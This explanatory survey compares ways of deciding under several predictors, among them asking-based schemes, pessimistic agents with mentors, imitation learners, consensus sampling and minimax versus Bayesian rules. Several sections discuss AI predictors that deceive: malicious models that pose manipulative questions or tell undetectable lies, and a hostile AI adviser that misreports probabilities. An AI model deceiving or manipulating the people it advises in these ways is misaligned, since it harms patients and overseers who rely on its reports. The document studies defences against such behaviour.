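In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Taylor explains why searching for disagreement is dangerous. A malicious predictor could deliberately disagree with the good one about a strange question that harms the person who reads it, for instance through manipulative wording. The search would find that question and put it to the person. Taylor thinks such a predictor is not unlikely, because a powerful system may consider hypotheses in which a simulated agent with its own aims produces the predictions.

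Taylor proposes that the system take questions only as they arrive and answer each before seeing the next. If the predictors with good records roughly agree, the system gives their answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the person, passes on the person's answer and scores every predictor against it. A malicious predictor can still wait for a question that suits it, but it cannot invent one, and questions that come up naturally are unlikely to be harmful to ask. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions the person has to answer would be not much more than proportional to the number of predictors.

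The predictors may disagree at a bad time, such as the middle of an operation. As a partial remedy, Taylor suggests predicting which questions will come up and asking early about any that cause disagreement. This brings back a search, so she wants the search to be weak. It should not examine how the predictors work inside or go through a huge number of possibilities. Picking one of 1,000 ordinary questions gives the predictors at most about 10 bits of influence over what the person reads, which is too little to compose a manipulative message.

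### An agent that assumes the worst and has a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine asking with the minimax rule for a system that acts over a long period. Their agent has a list of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the observation and reward that follow each action. The agent updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule and takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward under those models is highest.

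The table shows an invented example with three leading models. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the remaining models have a combined weight of 0.02.

| Policy | Model 1 (weight 0.6) | Model 2 (weight 0.3) | Model 3 (weight 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| New | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and tries the new policy. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third and keeps to the familiar policy. An agent using Bayesian averaging would choose the new policy.

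Such an agent would rarely explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor, according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn. It lets the mentor act if this reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that value is zero.

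If the true environment and the mentor's policy are on the agent's lists, the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. The proofs don't establish how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that no method can have limited regret in every environment, because some environments contain traps that nobody can leave.

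Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause such an event is at most

(1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the true model's initial weight. The number c is the relative weight of a gloomier model, which matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can separate these two models, so the ratio of their weights stays at c. While the gloomy model is among those that count, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will therefore do something else or defer to the mentor. Nobody has to define the event in advance, but the list must include models complex enough to recognise it.

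The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the probability below 5 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999995, so the agent may ignore only one two-millionth of the total weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which should raise the weight of the true model. The protection ends once the event has happened, even if the mentor caused it.

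In a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen concedes that nobody could run this agent as defined, and that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never do much better than a human. A commenter finds it strange that a conservative agent would not take drastic action even in an emergency. The result does imply that if an emergency called for something unprecedented, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave it to the mentor.

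### Training the agent against an adversary

Cohen later defended the idea in *Safety cases for Pessimism*, which describes a version for systems trained by trial and error. An adversary learns a world-model that gives the agent the lowest possible rewards while still fitting past data almost as well as the best available model. The agent learns to act inside this world-model.

Suppose that every lie in the training data received the lowest reward. The data fit both the hypothesis that all lies are punished and the hypothesis that only detectable lies are. The adversary selects the hypothesis that all lies are punished because it makes the agent's rewards lower. The agent can then test subtle lies inside that model and find that they fail, even if the most probable model implies that they would succeed.

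Cohen applies the same reasoning to reporters, programs that state what another system knows. In his example, reporters are trained on labelled videos to report whether a diamond is still in place. One reports what the system knows, and another reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both fit the training data, but if a thief fools the camera, only the first reports the theft. Raising the alarm whenever any plausible reporter indicates that the diamond is gone protects the diamond, even if nobody can tell which one reports what the system knows.

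The drawbacks of this pessimism are false alarms and inaction. If the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, the agent cannot act at all. Cohen gives the example of a far-fetched worry about a God who hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. He suggests collecting data on harmless actions, making bad models more complex so that less pessimism is needed, and being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying. He considers an agent that does too little a graceful failure. The post reports no experiment, and its argument depends on the adversary finding the harsh model. If training misses the hypothesis that all lies are punished, the agent may never face that punishment.

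### Acting only on the probability that all models share

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that tries to act as a human demonstrator would. The imitator has many models of the demonstrator and updates their weights each time the demonstrator acts. It ranks the models by weight, and a model is in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it. The probability that the imitator takes a given action is the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

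Suppose one model assigns probability 0.7 to the demonstrator sending a patient home and 0.3 to admitting them, while another assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator sends the patient home with probability 0.5, admits them with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. If any top model assigns an action probability zero, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

If an accurate model is in the top set, the imitator never chooses an action more often than the demonstrator would. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses. So if d is the demonstrator's probability of an action and θ is the probability of asking, the action's total probability is at most

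d + θd = (1 + θ)d.

With θ = 0.2, something the demonstrator does once in 1,000 cases happens at most 1.2 times in 1,000. These factors multiply from step to step, so protection over a long run depends on the system rarely needing to ask. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking falls to zero, and they give an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. Their results do not require the world to restart after a mistake, an assumption made in earlier formal work on imitation. The designers must set α a few orders of magnitude below the accurate model's initial weight, which they can only estimate.

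In a simulated example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with 531,441 models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in about 4 per cent of those steps. It needed far fewer questions than it had models because each answer counted against many models at once.

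*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses this imitator to restrain a system that seeks reward, penalising the system for departing from the imitator's behaviour, as measured by relative entropy. Since the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, the penalty is at least as large as one measured against the demonstrator. The system must be allowed to refuse to act, because the shared probabilities can add up to less than 1.

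### Objections to the imitation learner

The comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the imitation learner, describe a hard case for that learner. Suppose there are N models, one of them right, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, a single wrong model dissents and the rest are correct. Every decision is then a split of N − 1 against one, and the system can't tell which split is dangerous, so it has to ask each time. The number of questions is inversely proportional to the right model's initial weight. That weight may be extremely small if the models are long computer programs.

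Another comment sketches a way to ask fewer questions, assuming that malicious models are a small minority and that the others are safe to follow. Suppose at most 10 of 1,000 equally weighted models are malicious, and each gives a yes or no answer. If one answer leads by more than 10 votes, it would still lead without the malicious models, so the system can use it. Otherwise the vote is close, and asking for the correct answer removes almost half of the models when many remain. Once only about 10 are left, each question may remove just one. The system asks at most 19 questions instead of 999.

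This works only if malicious models do not vastly outweigh the right one. One participant thought the ratio could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected it to be much smaller, because a malicious model has to compute the truth and also when to deviate from it, which should make it more complex than an honest model. Someone replied that part of a program can be more complex than the whole, as when a short program generates a long one and runs it. The participants did not settle the question.

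Another commenter objected that the learner updates by Bayes' rule, while developers train neural networks in other ways and cannot be sure what kind of model they will get. He withdrew part of the objection after others explained that Bayesian updating stands for the training process, but he still thought most of the danger came from the differences between the two. Waiting for an answer may also be unsafe if many systems rely on this method, because they could all stop to ask at once.

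### Agreement without a person to ask

Consensus sampling applies a similar idea when nobody is available to answer. For the algorithm already described, Kalai and colleagues give the exact probability of abstaining after R attempts as

(1 − Z)^R.

Z is the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give to each answer. If two of three models are safe and share 20 per cent of their probability, Z is at least 0.1 however the third model behaves. With R = 10, the algorithm then abstains at most 35 per cent of the time. Guaranteeing an abstention rate below 1 per cent requires R = 44, which makes the limit on the risk 44 times the safe models' average risk.

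Kalai and colleagues prove such a limit on abstention only when most of the models are safe. The accuracy guarantee covers only one model. With just one safe model (s = 1), the limit on risk still holds, but a single hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain every time by giving probability zero to every answer the others might produce.

In a test with 30 image prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures and a third hid a credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, but it abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with R = 1, 23 per cent with R = 2, 10 per cent with R = 3 and none with R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12 per cent. The two ordinary sources were the same image generator, so they overlapped completely,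 unlike independently built models.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant that abstains less often but gives less protection. After R rejections, it tosses a coin and either abstains or returns one of the rejected answers, chosen from those that came closest to acceptance. In the earlier example with answers X, Y and Z and R = 3, the original algorithm abstains one time in eight and otherwise returns X. The variant abstains one time in 16 and returns Y or Z one time in 16, even though only one model supports each of those answers.

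### What each scheme costs

| Scheme | When it asks or refuses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| KWIK, n definite predictors | Surviving predictors disagree | At most n − 1 questions in total |
| KWIK, n fixed predictors with noisy answers | Predictions are too far apart | On the order of (n/ε²) ln(n/δ) questions in total |
| Taylor's scheme | Predictors with good records disagree on a question that has arrived | A pause for each question, with no proven limit on their number |
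| Pessimistic agent | The mentor looks better, or the agent's worst case is zero | Ever rarer deferrals, and rewards forgone through caution |
| Imitation learner | The top models' shared probability is below 1 | Ever rarer questions, but in hard cases about one per model |
| Consensus sampling | R candidates in a row fail | Refusals at a rate of (1 − Z)^R, and up to R times the safe models' risk |

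A hospital with eight definite predictors, one of them perfect, will ask at most seven questions, whether it treats 100 patients or a million. Consensus sampling does not change after a refusal, so a prompt that it refuses 10 per cent of the time today will have the same refusal rate next year. But it doesn't need anyone on call, while all seven of the hospital's questions could come on the same night. The schemes that ask also rely on the person's answers. If a clinician wrongly contradicts the perfect predictor once, the KWIK learner for definite answers will permanently remove that predictor.

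## What if the guarantee fails or some predictors are hostile?

Most of the guarantees so far hold only if at least one predictor on the list is accurate, so the decision-maker needs a reason to believe that one is. Some lists never contain an accurate predictor, and a clinician's mistake can leave a list without one.

### Where a guarantee could come from

One possible reason to expect an accurate predictor is that the predictors cover every possible cause. Suppose a regulator has to close one of two neighbouring hospitals, and a new hospital will take over its patients. Two forecasts for the new hospital, one based on each neighbour's records, cover both possibilities. One of them will be accurate if the regulator closes exactly one hospital and its patients all move to the new one without changing their habits.

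The decision-maker can also build the list from the most probable models in a larger collection, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does. If the listed models have a combined weight of 95 per cent and the weights are right, the list has a 5 per cent chance of missing the accurate model. Someone who trusts the weights fully could use them for Bayesian averaging instead, but building a list requires less trust, because only the total weight of the listed models has to be about right.

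A third source is a measured success rate. Suppose a program lists every diagnosis to which it gives more than some minimum probability. Its developers set aside 1,000 patients whose diagnoses they know, and lower the minimum until about 95 per cent of the lists contain the right diagnosis. This is a simple form of conformal prediction. Each list is called a prediction set, and the 95 per cent is the coverage. The method works for any program, though a poor one will produce long lists. It requires new patients to be exchangeable with the ones set aside, which means roughly that they come from the same mix, so coverage measured at the old hospital isn't guaranteed at the new one.

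### Acting on a set that is usually right

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, ask how to act on a set that contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. Nature may choose any distribution that respects this limit. It does the most damage by putting probability 1 − α on the worst outcome inside the set and α on the worst outcome outside it, unless the worst outcome of all is inside. The worst expected loss of an action is therefore

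worst loss inside + α × max(0, worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

and the minimax action makes this as small as possible. With α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary minimax rule for the set.

One of Wang and Dobriban's loss tables for chest X-rays shows the effect of the second term. Suppose the prediction set contains only pneumonia and α is 5 per cent. Antibiotics have a loss of 0 if the patient has pneumonia, but 70 if the patient has Covid-19. Ordering more tests has a loss of 3 for pneumonia and at most 6 for anything else. The worst expected loss is 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 for antibiotics and 3 + 0.05 × (6 − 3) = 3.15 for tests, so the rule selects tests even though pneumonia is the only diagnosis in the set. In a milder version of the table, antibiotics have a loss of at most 8 for diagnoses outside the set, so their worst expected loss falls to 0.4 and the rule selects them instead.

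Wang and Dobriban compared this rule, used with prediction sets designed for it, with a method that considers only losses inside the set. With the milder losses, their rule had a slightly higher average loss but made fewer critical mistakes, meaning choices of the worst possible action for a patient's condition. With the larger losses, the other method's average loss rose sharply as α increased, while their rule's average loss stayed stable and it made almost no critical mistakes. A third method relied only on the program's probabilities. With the milder losses, it had the lowest average loss but made many more critical mistakes. With the larger losses, its average loss was about the same as their rule's. In a simplified driving task, the term for losses outside the set also helped once α reached about 3 per cent.

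The proof that the rule is optimal assumes 95 per cent coverage for every kind of patient, while conformal prediction provides it only on average. Coverage could be 99 per cent for nine-tenths of patients and 59 per cent for the rest, and still average 95 per cent. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this gap and rely on their experiments to show that the rule still works.

### How long should the list be?

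Adding a predictor makes the guarantee more likely to hold but cannot lower the worst-case loss. We can weigh these effects using the formula, with forecasts in place of diagnoses. Suppose forecasts of A's kind have been accurate at 80 per cent of comparable hospitals, and at least one of A's and B's kinds has been accurate at 95 per cent. If neither forecast is accurate, every patient could be unfamiliar, and the loss would then be 20 points for the classifier, 8.75 for the checks and 5.5 for the nurses.

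| Policy | Worst loss using only A's 80 per cent | Worst loss using only the 95 per cent for A or B | Worst loss using both figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the classifier | 4.8 | 9.55 | 3.15 |
| Have a clinician check every output | 4.95 | 6.14 | 4.54 |
| Switch the classifier off | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The longer list is right more often, but its best guarantee is worse, at 5.5 compared with 4.8 for the shorter list, because a planner who knows only that A or B is probably accurate has to allow for B being accurate 95 per cent of the time. The list containing only A gives a better guarantee as long as A's kind of forecast is accurate more than about 68 per cent of the time.

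A planner who knows both success rates should use both. A then has at least an 80 per cent chance of being right, so the worst distribution puts 80 per cent on A, 15 per cent on B and 5 per cent on the worst case outside the list. The classifier's worst expected loss falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.15. Listing A and B as equals discards the evidence that A is usually right, which is more useful here than a longer list.

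### One wild forecast

A single added forecast can make the minimax rule useless. Suppose someone adds a forecast that every patient will be of one kind, z, to the list for the abstaining classifier. By Taylor's formula, a policy's worst cost under this forecast is

k(1 − π(z)) + π(z)/p_train(z),

where k is the cost of abstaining and π(z) is the probability of using the classifier on z. If z made up less than 1/k of the training data, 1/p_train(z) is greater than k, so any use of the classifier on z raises the cost above k. The best a policy can do under this forecast is to abstain and lose k. Always abstaining also loses k under every other forecast. The minimax value is therefore k, and the rule is indifferent between all policies that abstain on z and cost at most k under the other forecasts.

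In the earlier example where the policy had to compromise, k was 4, and the old records were 90 per cent injuries and 10 per cent fevers. Forecast p₁ was for the same mix, and p₂ was for half the patients to have fevers. We now add a forecast that every patient will have burns, which never appear in the old records. All the policies in the table abstain on burns, and all but the first use the classifier on every injury.

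| Policy | Worst cost under p₁ | Under p₂ | Under the burns forecast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain on everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Use the classifier on no fevers | 1.4 | 2.556 | 4 | 0.4 |
| On 1/9 of fevers | 1.356 | 2.333 | 4 | 0.356 |
| On 22 per cent of fevers | 1.314 | 2.647 | 4 | 0.314 |
| On 2/3 of fevers | 1.133 | 4 | 4 | 1.667 |

The minimax rule previously selected the third policy, but now all five policies have a largest cost of 4, so they tie. Removing dominated policies rules out abstaining on everyone, but every share of fevers from 1/9 to 2/3 remains, because a larger share is better under p₁ and worse under p₂.

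Applying minimax regret to these worst costs makes it possible to rank the policies again. No policy has a worst cost below 4 under the burns forecast, so abstaining on burns has no regret there, and p₁ and p₂ determine the choice. The rule uses the classifier on about 22 per cent of fevers, the same share as without the burns forecast.

This depends on how we define the benchmark. Suppose we compare each policy with one chosen by someone who knows both the accurate forecast and the classifier's losses. If the classifier is perfect on burns, that person would use it and lose nothing, so abstaining has a regret of 4 and the tie returns.

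The hospital could also drop the burns forecast as implausible. But the other two forecasts include no burns, so they don't determine what to do if a burns patient arrives. Giving the burns forecast a small weight avoids this problem. Suppose Nature may put at most 1 per cent on it. Any use of the classifier on burns could still cause unlimited harm, so the hospital abstains on them. Each of the five policies then scores 0.99 times its worst cost under p₁ and p₂, plus 0.04. The minimax policy for p₁ and p₂ again has the lowest score, 2.35.

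### An adviser who may be hostile

Anyone who wanted the classifier switched off could submit a wild forecast on purpose. As long as one predictor is accurate, a hostile one can make the minimax policy more cautious, but it cannot raise the policy's loss above the guaranteed level.

A planner with only one adviser lacks this protection. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a planner who lets an AI choose which patients receive a risky treatment. Each treated patient adds 1 to the payoff if the treatment helps and subtracts 1 if it doesn't, and untreated patients add nothing. The planner knows what share of each group the treatment would help, but not which patients. The AI has more information, and its objective is either the same as the planner's or the opposite. As a safeguard, the planner fixes the share of each group that the AI may treat.

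The table applies their formulas to the three age groups in their hospital example, with payoffs per patient. The planner allows treatment for as many patients as it would help.

| Age | Share the treatment helps | Payoff without the AI | Best case with the AI | Worst case with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.52 | −0.44 |
| 40–75 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Over 75 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

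For patients over 75, the planner without an AI treats nobody. An aligned AI treats exactly the 10 per cent who benefit, and a hostile one treats 10 per cent who don't. In the middle group, the planner without an AI treats everyone. A hostile AI that must treat 70 per cent leaves out 30 per cent who would have benefited, so treatment helps 40 per cent of the group and harms 30 per cent.

In every row, the AI can raise the payoff by exactly as much as it can lower it. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this holds whenever no relationship between the AI's information and the treatment's success is ruled out. A planner who gives the worst case more weight than the best should therefore ignore the AI, and one who gives the best case more weight should rely on it fully. Partial reliance is never strictly better than both of these options. Without the limit on treatment, the balance between possible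 gain and loss would be worse. Among the oldest patients, 90 per cent don't benefit from treatment, and a hostile AI could treat all of them, for a payoff of −0.9.

A planner can improve the trade-off between possible gain and possible loss by choosing what information the AI receives. Suppose the treatment helps 40 per cent of a group, and the planner can supply data that may identify certain successes but never imply a chance of success below 20 per cent. The 40 per cent average is preserved if a quarter of patients are certain successes and the rest have a 20 per cent chance. The planner therefore lets the AI treat a quarter of the group. An aligned AI treats the certain successes and gains 0.25, while a hostile one treats patients with a 20 per cent chance and loses 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15. With unrestricted data, a hostile AI could lose 0.25 for the same possible gain.

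According to Fudenberg and Liang, the best restriction in groups that the treatment usually doesn't help limits how strongly the data can indicate harm, but still lets them prove that the treatment will help someone. In groups that the treatment usually helps, the best restriction limits how strongly the data can indicate benefit instead. As the planner gives more weight to the worst case, the hospital stops relying on the AI first for patients over 75, then for those aged 40 to 75 and finally for the youngest group, whose success rate is closest to one half. But these restrictions also need a guarantee, because somebody has to know that the data can never imply a chance of success below 20 per cent.

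An earlier version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) had the AI report probabilities instead of choosing patients, which makes it a predictor in the sense used here. Suppose the treatment helps 40 per cent of patients, exactly those with some trait. A hostile AI can report that the treatment helps nobody with the trait and two-thirds of the other 60 per cent. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, which matches the known average, so the planner can't detect the lie and treats the 60 per cent without the trait, none of whom benefit. In this version, gains and losses are equal only if the treatment helps less than a third or more than two-thirds of each group. In between, a hostile predictor has more ways to mislead, and losses exceed gains.

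The earlier version also shows how to limit a hostile predictor's influence. If the treatment helps 25 per cent of patients, the planner can reveal only a trait that 1 per cent of patients have. The treatment can help at most about 25.3 per cent of the other patients, so no believable report would persuade the planner to treat them. A lie can then make the planner treat at most 1 per cent of patients wrongly, but an honest report can't help more than 1 per cent either.

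Both versions consider one decision by an AI that is either fully aligned or completely hostile. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment, and learning about the AI from its results, to future work.

### A margin of error around each predictor

Even if no predictor is hostile, all of them may be slightly wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start from a list of models that the decision-maker takes seriously but regards as simplifications. They let Nature choose any distribution, with a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest model on the list. They call the unlisted distributions a "protective belt" around the listed ones.

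If we measure distance by relative entropy and write the rule in terms of losses, the decision-maker minimises

max over P of [L(π, P) − λ minᵢ D(P‖Pᵢ)].

A large λ makes departures from the list expensive for Nature, and as λ grows without limit, the rule becomes the ordinary minimax rule. A small λ means little trust in the predictors. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, give a formula that makes the score easy to calculate:

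maxᵢ λ log Σₓ Pᵢ(x) exp(ℓ(π, x)/λ).

In the exponential rule described earlier, Nature could change the weights on the predictors. Here Nature changes the predictors' probabilities, so the exponential applies to the loss for each kind of patient. The table shows the scores when the hospital's list contains only forecast A.

| λ | Classifier | Checks | Nurses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 4 | 5.5 | Classifier |
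| 10 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.5 | Classifier |
| 5 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 | Checks |
| 1 | 17.0 | 5.9 | 5.5 | Nurses |

With λ = 5, Nature's best reply to the classifier raises the share of unfamiliar patients from 5 to 74 per cent, but its best reply to the checks raises it only to about 13 per cent. Nature departs further from the forecast when the departure does more harm. The nurses' score never changes because they do equally well with both kinds of patient.

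The score also limits the loss under distributions that are not on the list, because the loss under any distribution is at most the score plus that distribution's penalty (Andrews and colleagues point this out). For the checks at λ = 5, forecast B has a penalty of 3.4 points, so the limit is 7.6, and the actual loss under B is 6. This limit would have protected the hospital even if nobody had thought of forecast B.

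Adding predictors to the list still makes the rule more cautious, because each new one lowers the penalty on the distributions near it. But the margin of error doesn't cover burns at any value of λ if every forecast gives them a probability of zero, because relative entropy is then infinite for any distribution that includes them.

A planner can replace the penalty with a hard limit on how wrong a predictor may be, or use both. Andrews and colleagues illustrate the choice with an experiment run by two teams, only one of which the researcher trusts. A hard limit can require the trusted team's data to follow the model while leaving the other team's data unrestricted, which allows for the possibility that the other team invented all of it. A penalty alone treats departures from the model the same way whichever team produced them. Using both rules out errors by the trusted team and treats larger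 errors by the other team as less plausible. Similarly, the hospital could fix the share of injuries if it trusted that part of a forecast, and allow for errors in the rest.

Concern about errors doesn't always change the decision. Andrews and colleagues prove that in large samples under squared error, the usual maximum likelihood estimate remains optimal if the researcher adds no hard limits or fixes only certain averages. The estimate needs adjusting if the limits also cover quantities such as variances.

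### Hypotheses about part of the world

A predictor has to assign a probability to everything the policy might encounter, and it may be wrong somewhere even if it is partly right. Suppose a nearby clinic sends the hospital the same group of patients every Monday, so the hospital is confident that 5 per cent of that day's patients are unfamiliar. If it knows nothing about the other days, any complete forecast would have to include made-up figures for the rest of the week.

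A partial hypothesis avoids this by including every distribution that fits what it specifies, which here is that 5 per cent of Monday's patients are unfamiliar. The minimax policy then uses the classifier on Mondays and nurses on the other six days. If equal numbers of patients come each day, its worst-case loss is (1 + 6 × 5.5)/7, or about 4.9 points per patient, compared with 5.5 for using nurses all week.

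With several partial hypotheses Φ₁, …, Φₙ, the hospital can give each one a weight and minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ max over P in Φᵢ of L(π, P).

This averages across the hypotheses and takes the worst case within each. It becomes Bayesian averaging if every hypothesis contains a single distribution, and the minimax rule if there is only one hypothesis. Suppose the hospital gives a weight of 0.9 to the Monday hypothesis and 0.1 to a hypothesis that allows anything. On Mondays, the classifier's score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, compared with about 4.5 for the checks and 5.5 for the nurses.

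The rule can also learn. If the truth fits one of the hypotheses and that hypothesis starts with a positive weight, then with probability 1 any shortfall between the policy's performance and what that hypothesis guarantees shrinks to zero. The hospital would benefit from being right about Mondays even without an accurate forecast for the rest of the week. A later theory, infra-Bayesianism, develops this combination of partial hypotheses and worst cases much further.

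The learning result assumes that rewards count for less the later they arrive, that the hospital's decisions don't affect which patients come, and that the hospital can work out how well every option would have turned out. Under these conditions, the hospital never has to experiment. But the result doesn't limit how long the learning takes, so it doesn't protect the hospital on opening day.

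## What have direct comparisons of the rules found?

If the accuracy guarantee holds and we compute both rules exactly, minimax must have the lower worst-case loss and Bayesian averaging the lower average loss. Experiments can still show how large these differences are, and what happens when a learner solves either problem only approximately or meets conditions that no predictor described.

### Three environments, one of them unusual

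Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, compared the rules on simulated data from three environments (data sources with different distributions). The task is to predict a number Y from a number X between −4 and 4. In each environment, Y follows one straight line when X is negative and another when X is positive, plus noise. The slopes for negative and positive X are −0.5 and 4 in the first environment, 3 and 0.5 in the second, and 2.5 and 1 in the third, so the second and third environments are fairly similar. The test data come from the same three environments, so the accuracy guarantee holds.

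With unlimited data, equal-weight averaging would have slopes of 1.67 and 1.83, and the minimax rule would have slopes of 1.25 and 2.25. The simulation's equations then imply the following mean squared errors.

| Rule | First environment | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 25.29 | 9.73 | 3.95 | 12.99 |
| Minimax | 16.58 | 16.58 | 8.58 | 13.92 |

Averaging favours the two environments that resemble each other. The minimax rule moves towards the unusual one until the first and second environments have the same error. This lowers the worst error by 34 per cent and raises the average error by 7 per cent. The error in the third environment more than doubles, but this doesn't affect the minimax choice because it is still not the worst error.

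The researchers came close to these figures with only 1,000 training cases. They used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the cases into regions and predicts one value for each region. An ordinary forest chooses these values to minimise the average error. The researchers kept the regions but recomputed the values to minimise the largest error in any environment. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the largest error fell from 24.88 to 16.75, while the average error rose from 12.82 to 13.65. Redrawing the regions to minimise the largest error as well took about 37 times as long and lowered that error only to 16.54.

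They also tried five environments that were random portions of the same data, so there were no real differences between them to prepare for. The minimax forest still did about as well as the ordinary one.

### Interest rates under three models of the American economy

*Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) compares the rules on a harder problem, in which the predictors are three rival models of the US economy. In the forward-looking model, people base prices and spending on what they expect to happen, and inflation does not depend on its own past values. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend on their own past values, so they respond slowly to the central bank. The third model mixes the two.

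The central bank follows a formula that sets the interest rate from last quarter's rate, inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. A policy is a choice of the three coefficients in this formula. Its loss is

Var(inflation) + λ Var(output gap) + φ Var(change in the interest rate),

where λ and φ express how much the bank cares about steady output and steady interest rates. The table gives the losses for λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. The first row shows the best that any policy can do in each model, even with a more complicated formula.

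| Policy | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible in each model | 9.6 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| Designed for the forward-looking model | 10.0 | 28.8 | Unstable | Unlimited |
| Designed for the mixed model | 12.0 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 36.9 |
| Designed for the backward-looking model | 14.4 | 25.8 | 11.5 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian, equal weights | 12.1 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 15.8 |
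| Minimax | 12.3 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 18.4 |

Trusting the wrong model can be disastrous. The policy designed for the forward-looking model makes large, lasting changes to interest rates. These changes work well if people anticipate them, but otherwise the economy swings more and more widely.

Both the Bayesian and the minimax policy avoid this. Compared with the Bayesian policy, the minimax policy lowers the worst loss by only 4 per cent, from 22.5 to 21.5, but raises the average loss by 17 per cent. Nearly all of the extra loss occurs if the backward-looking model is accurate, in which case the minimax policy's loss is 89 per cent above the lowest possible. For comparison, Levin and Williams calculate that the loss in the 1970s, a decade of high inflation, was about 125 per cent above that of the 1990s.

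The reason is that the mixed economy is hard to stabilise. Its loss is at least 19.5 under any policy, so the minimax rule concentrates on it and lets the loss in the backward-looking model rise until the two are equal. Levin and Williams call this sensitivity to a model's baseline loss "a problematic feature of the minimax approach". The largest regret, measured against the best possible policy in each model, is 3.0 for the Bayesian policy and 10.2 for the minimax policy. A bank that wanted to limit its largest regret would therefore prefer the Bayesian policy to the minimax policy, although Levin and Williams did not compute a minimax regret policy.

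The result is different for a bank that puts no weight on output (λ = 0, with φ = 0.5). The minimax policy then lowers the worst loss from the Bayesian policy's 7.5 to 6.7 and raises the average loss by only about 2 per cent. But neither policy does well, since even the Bayesian policy's average loss is 61 per cent above the best possible.

Levin and Williams explain the contrast by how quickly the loss in each model rises as a policy moves away from the best one for that model. With λ = 1, the losses rise slowly over a wide range of coefficients, so a compromise can be nearly as good in each of the three models as that model's best policy. With λ = 0, the best response to the output gap differs so much between the models that no choice of weights can produce a good compromise. In the backward-looking model, the bank can influence inflation only through output, so it has to respond strongly.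 In the other two, it can influence inflation through people's expectations, and a strong response to output does harm.

### What insurance cost in the euro area

In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) took four models in use at the European Central Bank and similarly compared the minimax policy with a Bayesian policy that gave each model a weight of 1/4.

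| Weight on output (λ) | Fall in worst loss under minimax | Rise in average loss | Weight on one model that would justify minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 17% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 9% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 96.1% |

The last column gives the least favourable weight on the model with the highest losses. A Bayesian would have to be almost certain of that model to choose the minimax policy. Its losses are so high that they largely determine even an equally weighted average, so the minimax rule could reduce the worst loss only a little further.

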